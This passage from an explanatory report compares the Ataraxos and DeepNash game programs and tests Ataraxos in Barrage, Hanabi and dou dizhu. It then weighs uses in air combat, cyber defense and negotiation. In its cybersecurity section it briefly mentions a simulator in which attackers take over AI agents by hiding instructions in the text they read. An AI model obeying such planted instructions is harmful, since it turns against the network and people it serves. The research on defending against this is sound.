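Ataraxos and DeepNash both played the same five programs from the 2012 contest in Australia. Ataraxos played 100 games against each program, and DeepNash played 800. The table shows the share of games each system won.

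| Opponent | Ataraxos | DeepNash |
|---|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 99% | 99.7% |
| Celsius | 98% | 98.2% |
| Celsius1.1 | 97% | 97.9% |
| Peternlewis | 98% | 99.9% |
| Vixen | 99% | 100% |

DeepNash did slightly better against all five, but this is poor evidence that it was the stronger program. At scores this high, one game in 100 changes the Elo gap greatly. The difference between scoring 98 and 99 percent is about 120 points, as much as Ataraxos gains from its entire search. The tests may also have used different rules. Some of the older programs make illegal repetitive moves, so Perolat and colleagues allowed such moves and threw out any games that ended in a draw because of them.

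Beating weak programs more often also takes a somewhat different skill from beating strong players. Celsius1.1 sometimes won by attacking early with a high-ranking piece, a gamble that usually fails. Perolat and colleagues point out that even a perfect equilibrium policy might lose some games this way. A program could lose fewer such games by guarding against reckless attacks, yet do worse against an expert who never makes them.

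The results against people are much more informative, and they favor Ataraxos. Niemeijer beat DeepNash at the 2023 world championship but won only 1 of his 20 games against Ataraxos. If DeepNash had been as strong as Ataraxos, he would have had about a 5 percent chance of winning each game against it. That win could have been luck, but DeepNash also lost to most of the other highly ranked players it faced.

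Ataraxos also did better than DeepNash in the world championship demonstrations, but the two programs faced different players, so these results don't establish how many games out of 100 Ataraxos would win against DeepNash. DeepNash could in principle do worse against people and still beat Ataraxos, just as scissors can lose to rock and beat paper. Its style would have to trouble Ataraxos far more than Niemeijer's did, which seems unlikely, but only a match between the two programs could rule it out.

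## Do the methods work in other games?

A method can succeed in one game for reasons that don't apply to others, so Sokota and colleagues built versions of Ataraxos for three more games: Barrage Stratego, in which two players compete; Hanabi, in which all the players cooperate; and *dou dizhu*, in which one player faces a team of two. They call every version Ataraxos, but they trained separate networks from scratch for each game.

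### Barrage Stratego

Barrage uses the ordinary board and rules, but each side has only 8 pieces: the Marshal, the General, a Miner, two Scouts, the Spy, a Bomb and the Flag. Players can put them anywhere on their four rows, which allows about 1.6 trillion setups, compared with 10^33 in the full game. With so few pieces, one lost battle can decide a game, and good players have to take more risks and bluff more.

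Ataraxos played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, each of whom had won two Barrage world titles. They played on Strategus, with 5 minutes in reserve and 1 free second per move. In the first three series, Ataraxos used its policy networks without search.

| Opponent | World ranking | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws | Ataraxos's effective win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
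| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

Ataraxos had an effective win rate of 64.5 percent over all 200 games. This is well below the 85 percent it scored against Niemeijer in full Stratego, but single games of Barrage depend more on luck. The combined result is strong evidence that Ataraxos is better than these players as a group. The first series against Niemeijer is weak evidence on its own, because an equally strong program would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. For the second series, that chance is under 1 percent.

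The two series are not a clean test of whether search caused the rise from 55 to 67 percent. Niemeijer had already faced the same setup policy and a similar style of play, which should have helped him in the second series. The team also chose him for that series because he had lost the first by the smallest margin. Players picked for a good result have often been a little lucky, so his score might have fallen even against an unchanged program. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is. Chance alone could also explain the difference, since a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 6-point drop to a 30-point gain.

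### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. They try to build a stack of each color in order and score a point for every card they play correctly, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's limited hints to tell a teammate something about the teammate's own hand.

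Earlier programs already scored close to the maximum of 25 points. The program in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) held the two-player record. It briefly retrained its network during the game. For three to five players, Sokota and colleagues compared Ataraxos with the programs in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), which used a standard policy gradient method and no search. The table shows average scores and the share of games in which Ataraxos's team scored all 25 points.

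| Players | Earlier record | Ataraxos, nobody searches | Ataraxos, everyone searches | Perfect games, nobody searches | Perfect games, everyone searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.62 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.76 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.59 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 24.09 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

Without search, Ataraxos fell short of the earlier record in every version of Hanabi. These results are therefore good evidence for its search but not for its self-play training, which did slightly worse than the standard method Forkel and colleagues used.

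The average score also rose as more players used search. In five-player games, the first player to search raised it by 0.52, the second by 0.21, the third by 0.13 and the fourth by 0.05. The fifth added only 0.02, which is within the margin of error.

This might not have worked, because a player can learn from a teammate's choice of hint only by knowing how the teammate chooses. If the teammate searches, an exact approach has to repeat that search for every hand the teammate might be holding. Fickinger and colleagues put the number of possible hands at up to about 10 million. Ataraxos avoids this calculation by having each player search separately and treat the others as if they were following the trained policy. This assumption is slightly wrong when the others are searching too, but the search usually stays close enough to the trained policy that the error seems to do little harm.

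Because the shortcut holds the teammate's policy fixed, the search cannot find improvements that require two players to change their moves together, such as an unusual hint that helps only if the teammate reads it in a new way. Fickinger and colleagues designed their program to look for such joint changes, and it took about three minutes per move. Ataraxos matched its score with about a hundredth of the computation.

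With two players, Ataraxos is better described as matching the older program than beating it. Its lead is about as large as the published standard error of the older program's score, 0.03, though Sokota and colleagues say that their improvements were statistically significant in every version.

The claim of a new record with four and five players depends on leaving out programs with hand-written strategies. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the rule-based program WTFWThat, with search added, as scoring 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94 with three, four and five players. Ataraxos scored slightly higher with three players but lower with four and much lower with five.

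WTFWThat is so strong because it uses hints as a code, a trick that *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) traces to coding theory and puzzles about guessing the color of one's own hat. With five players, there are eight basic kinds of hint, since a player can tell any of four teammates about either a color or a number. Suppose the players have agreed on a rule that turns each visible hand into a recommended move, numbered 0 to 7. If the four teammates' numbers are 3, 6, 1 and 4, they add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the player gives hint number 6. The first teammate can see the hands worth 6, 1 and 4, which add up to 11, and works out that only a 3 would give the right remainder. The other three do the same, so all four learn their recommended moves from one hint.

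Ataraxos had to find its conventions through self-play, and it did not find one this efficient. It is still fair to call Ataraxos the best learning program in these tests, but people had already written a better five-player strategy by hand.

### Dou dizhu

*Dou dizhu* is one of the most popular card games in China. One player, the landlord, starts with 20 cards and plays alone against two peasants with 17 each. On each turn, a player either beats the last combination of cards or passes. A side wins when any of its players runs out of cards. The peasants cannot see each other's hands, so they have to cooperate through the cards they play.

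Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, and against PerfectDou's predecessor, DouZero. The programs played each of 10,000 deals twice, swapping roles the second time so that neither benefited from better cards. Ataraxos won by an average of 0.199 points per deal against PerfectDou and 0.350 against DouZero. Without search, it won by 0.152 and 0.286, so the policy network accounts for about three quarters of the lead over PerfectDou. The tests did not include games against people.

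Two of the team's members appear to have already presented the policy network separately. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reported the same two scores for their program, which learned with a different way of estimating advantages.

Fan and Farina were trying to remove a source of noise that hidden information makes worse. Suppose Ann and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't. If Ben chooses at random, each of Ann's choices is worth 0 on average, but an estimate based on one game will be either +1 or −1, depending on what Ben chose. More training doesn't remove this noise, because Ben has to keep randomizing. Fan and Farina trained a network to estimate the value of every choice Ben could have made, then averaged those values using his probabilities, which gives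 the correct value of 0 in this example. The network takes everyone's cards as input during training, but the policy that plays the game does not.

The method has to consider every possible choice, and a *dou dizhu* player can have thousands of combinations to choose from. The program therefore builds each combination in small steps, with at most 35 options per step, and Ataraxos searches at each step.

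Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful to the peasants because it improves their coordination. The evidence is mixed. The table shows how many points per deal each side gained by adding search against each opponent.

| Opponent | Gain from search as the peasants | Gain from search as the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos without search | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| Ataraxos with search | 0.084 | 0.131 |
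| PerfectDou | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| DouZero | 0.126 | 0.003 |

Search helped the peasants more than the landlord against two of the four opponents, and less against the other two. Most of these figures have standard errors of about 0.04, so only the difference against DouZero is large enough to be suggestive. Search helps overall, but it is not clear that it helps partners more than it helps the landlord.

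### Why equilibrium promises less to a team

Games in which players share a goal lack two properties of two-player contests. In a two-player contest, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a fixed average score against any opponent, and all equilibria have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

Forkel and colleagues give a small example in which two partners each choose one of three options at the same time. The table shows the score both receive.

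| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both players always choose C, neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But they get only half of what they would if both chose A or both chose B. Self-play may therefore settle on a poor equilibrium.

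Players who have learned a good equilibrium together can still fail with new partners. If one pair has learned to choose A and another has learned to choose B, a player from each will score −2 together. Forkel and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi. Their three-player program with the record score of 24.76 averaged only 3.57 when they mixed players from separate training runs. Pushing the programs much harder towards randomness during training nearly solved this, raising the mixed score to 24.28 while lowering the ordinary score only to 24.48.

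Ataraxos's Hanabi scores come from teams in which every player uses the same networks. Sokota and colleagues did not report how it plays with people or with separately trained partners, so the scores don't show whether it would play well with either.

Team games add another difficulty, because players may need to be unpredictable to an opponent but predictable to each other. Suppose two peasants each choose left or right, and they win if they choose the same side and the landlord guesses the other side. If the peasants could secretly share a coin toss, they would win half the time. If they toss separate coins, they match half the time and win a quarter of the games. If both always choose left and the landlord always guesses left, the peasants never win, but this is still an equilibrium because neither peasant gains by switching alone.

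The proofs behind magnetic mirror descent cover two-player competitive games, so they don't apply to Hanabi or *dou dizhu*. The search method has some separate theoretical support in cooperative games, but the evidence that the training works with teams comes only from experimental results.

### What stayed the same

All four versions of Ataraxos combine self-play, a belief network and search, but the team changed much of the rest.

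| | Stratego | Barrage | Hanabi | *Dou dizhu* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of policy network | Transformer | Transformer | LSTM | Transformer |
| Parameters in the network that chooses moves | 14.7 million | 6.1 million | 5.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Push towards randomness | Falls throughout | Falls, then stays constant | Falls by less than a fifth | Constant, then falls |
| Learning rate | Constant, then falls, then constant | Constant | Falls throughout | Constant, then falls |
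| Optimizer | Adam | Adam | Adam | Muon |
| Rollouts per search | 1,000 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Length of each rollout | 40 moves | 10 moves | To the end of the game | To the end of the game |

(An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. An optimizer is the rule that turns the training loss into changes to the network's parameters. In Stratego and Barrage, the two rows about randomness and learning rates describe the move network.)

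The team also changed how far ahead the program looks to judge a move. In Barrage, the program gives all the weight to the forecast on the player's next turn, compared with half in full Stratego.

Dynamic damping, which the team presents as its central idea, does not seem necessary in every game. It reduces both the learning rate and the pull towards the magnet policy during training. In Barrage, the learning rate for moves never changed, and by the formula in the paper, the pull reached its minimum after about 560 iterations, probably a small part of a 12-day run. The program still beat the world's best players, even though neither was being reduced in the move network for probably most of that run. Reducing both may be important in full Stratego, where removing either reduction made the program weaker.

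The low cost carried over better to the other games. At the price used for the main training run, training cost about $3,100 for Barrage and under $600 for *dou dizhu*. Training for each version of Hanabi took three days on one L40, a cheaper Nvidia processor.

"General" is therefore a fair description of the design but not of the finished systems. An expert applying the design to a new game would still have to choose a network, a way of estimating advantages, training schedules and search settings. Sokota and colleagues made those choices themselves, and they don't say how many combinations they tried for each game or whether the approach failed in any other games.

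The three extra games are also easier tests of handling hidden information than Stratego is. A five-player Hanabi deal has more than 5 × 10^27 possibilities, but that figure appears to count all the hands together. Each player can see every hand but their own, whose four cards allow at most 25^4, or about 390,000, arrangements. In *dou dizhu*, the landlord has to consider how 34 unseen cards are split between two players, which allows at most 2.3 billion possibilities. These games show that the design can handle partners and teams, but only full Stratego tests it with such a large amount of hidden information.

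Fan and Farina offer stronger evidence that the learning method can work with little retuning. They used the same network design and mostly the same settings in every game they tried, changing mainly how long they trained and how many games went into each update. Besides *dou dizhu*, they tried two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where their program narrowly outscored Slumbot, a strong poker program, over a million hands. They did not consider the win decisive, and the margin was less than twice the reported uncertainty.

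### Generals.io

The best evidence from outside the team comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players start in hidden places on a grid, build armies by taking territory, and try to capture each other's general. They see only their own squares and those next to them, and both move at the same time, every half second.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only from wins and losses, with no human games. The generals started close together in its first training games, because an untrained program would almost never find a distant one. The finished program has no belief network and does no search.

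It ranked first in all ten weekly standings while it played on the public site, and won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The longer series gave its human opponent far more chances to find a weakness than Niemeijer had in 20 games of Stratego. But a move every half second gives a computer an advantage, so part of the lead may come from speed.

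This success suggests that search and a separate belief network are not always necessary. The policy network may form some beliefs of its own. Straka and colleagues found a part of it that seemed to track where the enemy general might be. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, this part focused on the correct block of nine squares 32 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess.

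Straka and colleagues tested two techniques from Ataraxos in Generals.io. Using a running average of the network's parameters added 65 Elo points on average after the early stages of training. Filtering out moves with small advantages made training faster. In Stratego, it had also made the program learn more from each game, but in Generals.io it did not. That unexpected benefit may therefore depend on the game or on other details of training.

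The team also left out the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and training remained stable. Three different pairs of schedules for the learning rate and the push towards randomness gave similar results, though the team ran each only once. This is evidence that the exact schedule matters less than Sokota and colleagues suggest. It doesn't show that a program can do without a schedule, because all three pairs reduced both quantities over time.

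*AlphaDefect* (November 2026) describes an expert-level program that uses a similar kind of search in Slay the Spire 2, a game in which a single player builds a deck of cards and fights monsters. In some of the hardest fights, the program samples possible hidden states and lets its network play on from each one, using only what a player could see. In one test, a version that could see the true future won only 2.8 percentage points more often, so better guesses about hidden cards would help little. But unlike a Stratego opponent, the monsters do not bluff or learn from how the player behaves, so the program does not have to solve the problem that makes Stratego hard.

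## Could the methods guide decisions outside games?

According to Zewe, people could adapt Ataraxos to help with military maneuvers, business negotiations and cybersecurity. Farina said in MIT News' *Games people — and machines — play* that he would like to see other developers build the new techniques into their systems. Sokota and colleagues, who tested Ataraxos only on games, are more guarded in the team's paper. They write that practical AI is now within reach for many problems where "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

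Board games have fixed rules and clear winners, while negotiations, markets and wars usually don't. An Ars Technica journalist raised this objection in an article excerpted in MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*. The team answered that the gap is smaller than it looks, because work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it.

Even so, a policy can only be as good as the model. In the small bluffing game from earlier, Red should bluff with a weak piece a third of the time if a failed bluff costs 2. Suppose the cost is 2 in the model but 9 in reality. An opponent who notices will stand against every advance, and Red will average −0.5 per game. Although Red's policy is the exact solution to the model, Red would have done better by never bluffing, which averages +0.5.

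Speed matters as well as accuracy. Ataraxos finished 163 million training games in a week. At one minute of computing per game, they would have taken about 310 years on one processor, or nearly four months on 1,000. The table compares Stratego with the proposed uses on speed and the methods' other requirements.

| | Rules | Score | Trial games | What the other side may be hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
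| Stratego | Fixed | Win, draw or loss | Millions per day | The positions of 40 pieces of known types |
| Combat between two aircraft | Mostly physics | Fairly clear | Cheap in a flight simulator | Position, equipment, intentions |
| Network defense | Change with the software | Differs between attacker and defender | Slow if realistic | Flaws the defender has never heard of |
| Business negotiation | Few, and the parties can change them | Differs between the parties and is partly private | Cheap only with simulated people | Preferences, deadlines, rival offers |

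### Air combat and wargames

Helsing, a German defense company, has already brought self-play to military aircraft with a different program, Centaur. It trained Centaur to fight beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles. A Helsing vice president told European Security & Defence (2025) that Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours of simulation.

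In May and June 2025, Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) says a safety pilot could take back control at any time. On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The system flew the maneuvers and told the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. In some scenarios, the testers cut off data from command and control to see how well Centaur coped.

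The flights are good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a real jet in this kind of exercise. Neither account gives a score, so the flights provide little evidence that it fights better than a pilot. More recently, Centaur beat real pilots several times in simulated combat, according to Helsing in n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). Helsing wants Centaur to fly the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet due to make its first test flight in 2027.

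Marcus Wandt, a test pilot who flew with Centaur, told The War Zone it is "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. He is also chief innovation officer at Saab, which makes the Gripen, so he is not a neutral judge. His colleague Johan Segertoft stressed that the pilot remains in command and is freed to attend to other things.

A duel between two aircraft suits self-play unusually well because it is short and its result is fairly clear. A whole campaign is much harder to score. Planners would have to decide how many aircraft a port is worth, or how bad it would be to draw a third country into the war, and changing any of these values could change the recommended policy.

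Training officers is a less demanding use, because a bad move by the program would do little harm in a classroom. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, favor AI opponents in wargames because real adversaries change and adapt. They want such opponents to strengthen officers' own analysis rather than replace it, and they call for clear doctrine, trained instructors and continuing evaluation. However, an opponent trained like Ataraxos may not play like any enemy the officers are likely to meet.

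The US military helped pay for the research on Ataraxos. Four of the six authors, Sokota, Kolter, Fan and Farina, disclosed support from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps. The paper lists three awards by number without giving their purpose. The office pays for a lot of basic research, so the funding shows that it is interested in this kind of work but doesn't show that the Navy plans to use Ataraxos. All six authors declared no competing interests.

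### Defending a computer network

Cybersecurity researchers already solve simulated games between attackers and defenders. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe a common procedure:

1. Simulate every pairing of a few attack policies with a few defense policies.
2. Compute an equilibrium, which tells each side how often to use each of its policies.
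3. Train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture, add both to the collection, and start again.

With 20 policies on each side, there are 400 pairings, and each needs many runs of the simulator. Much faster simulators exist, but they are usually less accurate because they leave out details of the machines, programs and network traffic. A Stratego simulator can be both fast and accurate because the game's rules fit on a few pages.

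Lanier and colleagues save time by simulating only the pairings that matter most to the equilibrium and using a trained model to predict the rest. They tested this on two cyber-defense simulators. In one, the network consists of AI agents that an attacker can take over by hiding instructions in the text they read. With the smallest computing budgets, the method found less exploitable policies than the alternatives. The simulated attackers can use only the attacks that the programmers included, but a real attacker may find others.

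The scoring also weakens the guarantee that an equilibrium policy provides. In Stratego, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent's mistakes can only help a player who follows such a policy. An intrusion, however, might earn the attacker $10,000 and cost the company $1 million. In equilibrium, attackers cannot gain by switching to another attack, but an attacker who makes a mistake or simply wants to cause damage could still hurt the company more than the equilibrium attack would.

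*PoolFlip* (2025) applies the same general procedure to a simplified security game. The resulting defenses worked against a wider range of evolving attackers, but according to the paper, these methods are only beginning to be used in network defense and intrusion detection.

### Negotiation

Suppose a supplier and a buyer can gain $100 between them by making a deal. Each secretly names the share it wants. If the two demands add up to no more than $100, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they make no deal and get nothing.

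Self-play might settle on a supplier who demands $60 and a buyer who demands $40. This is an equilibrium because either would lose by asking for more or less. But every other split of the $100 is also an equilibrium, so a second training run might settle on $40 for the supplier and $60 for the buyer. The table shows the results of pairing the policies with new partners.

| Supplier | Buyer | Total demanded | Supplier gets | Buyer gets |
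|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | First run | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Second run | Second run | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| First run | Second run | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Second run | First run | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| First run | A person who expects half | $110 | $0 | $0 |

Both runs look perfect in training, but the supplier from the first run gets nothing from a buyer who merely wants an even split.

A real supplier also wouldn't know the total was $100. Ataraxos could check its guesses after each training game, but a supplier may never learn the most a buyer would have paid, even after signing a deal. A simulator would have to use made-up buyers, and a belief network would learn about those buyers rather than real ones.

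At Meta, Farina helped build Cicero, a program that negotiates in a game of shifting alliances. He told MIT News that Cicero would not join an alliance against its own interest, and could detect that players were probably lying if their proposals went against their own incentives. It could do this because the game's rules make each player's goal clear, while a buyer's incentives are much harder to read.

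Even good information about the other side may not lead to a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language models what their negotiating partners valued. The models used this accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers influenced the final terms more than either side's priorities did. In Stratego, Ataraxos's search uses guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces to choose a move, by playing out each option against those guesses. To do the same in a negotiation, it would need a realistic simulation of how the other side responds.

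People's responses depend partly on what they consider fair. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate their offers from probabilities about the other side. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their trades. The people seemed to expect others to turn down unfair offers. This is some evidence that calculation alone can work in bargaining, at least in an experiment. But rejections may matter more to a company that has to deal with the same supplier next year.

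Reinforcement learning can do well when the task is narrow and easy to score. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a small language model trained as a buyer. Against GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that it had not faced in training, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role. The trained buyer reached a deal 75 percent of the time. Some other models reached deals more often, but frequently by conceding too much. The seller in this test was a program, so the result is weak evidence about bargaining with people.

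Competition adds another difficulty that would matter in markets. In the tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a policy trained only on one-to-one negotiations rarely found a trading partner once rivals were competing for scarce demand. A version trained among rivals avoided that problem but failed because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training. A trading program that learned from past prices would face a similar risk, because records of what other traders did can't show how they would have responded to the program's orders.

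### Learning to work with strangers

Farina and several colleagues at Meta had already studied why self-play fails with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in games involving cooperation, self-play would not guarantee good results with human partners even with unlimited computing power. In their clearest example, two programs that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not invent English.

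Researchers studied a version of Diplomacy that allows no talking. In the game, seven players compete for territory and need one another's support. An earlier program, DORA, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself.

Their remedy resembles Ataraxos's pull towards a random policy, but it pulls towards a policy that imitates people. Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, but B scores 0.1 higher. A program with a pull of strength 0.1 plays B 23 percent of the time, and one with a pull of 0.02 plays it 94 percent of the time. The team's program, Diplodocus, models the other players as staying close to human habits and uses a weaker pull for itself. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of it had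 the highest average scores among players with more than two games.

This approach needs records of how people play. Many records of Diplomacy games are online, but companies rarely publish their negotiations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prepare a program for unfamiliar partners without such records.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports progress in Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks work together. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play programs averaged 172 points with partners from the same training run but only 36 with partners from other runs. In another, the scores were 145 and −81. The researchers then asked language models to write programs that would work with unknown partners, but the models could test each program only by pairing it with a copy of itself. In the first kitchen, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged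 198 with themselves and 191 with programs it had written in separate sessions. Programs written by language models had the best scores with separately made partners in all six kitchens.

Two sessions of the same model have a lot in common, so they may agree more easily with each other than with a person. Chirra and colleagues accept that success in this test is necessary but not sufficient. They also tried Hanabi, where their best method combined a written program with self-play. It set new records with bots trained on human games, but they did not test it with people.

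In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained a group of self-play programs in many computer-generated kitchens. These programs developed different habits. When holding an onion below a pot, for example, some tended to walk left and others to turn to the pot. The researchers then trained a new program with the whole group as partners, so that it could not rely on any one habit. The new program also had to predict what would happen next, which is difficult without anticipating the partner.

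In cooking games with 73 people in two kitchens, the new program scored higher on average than five alternatives, although four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. However, the cooks in these games share a goal, so they have no reason to mislead each other, whereas a buyer and a supplier often do.
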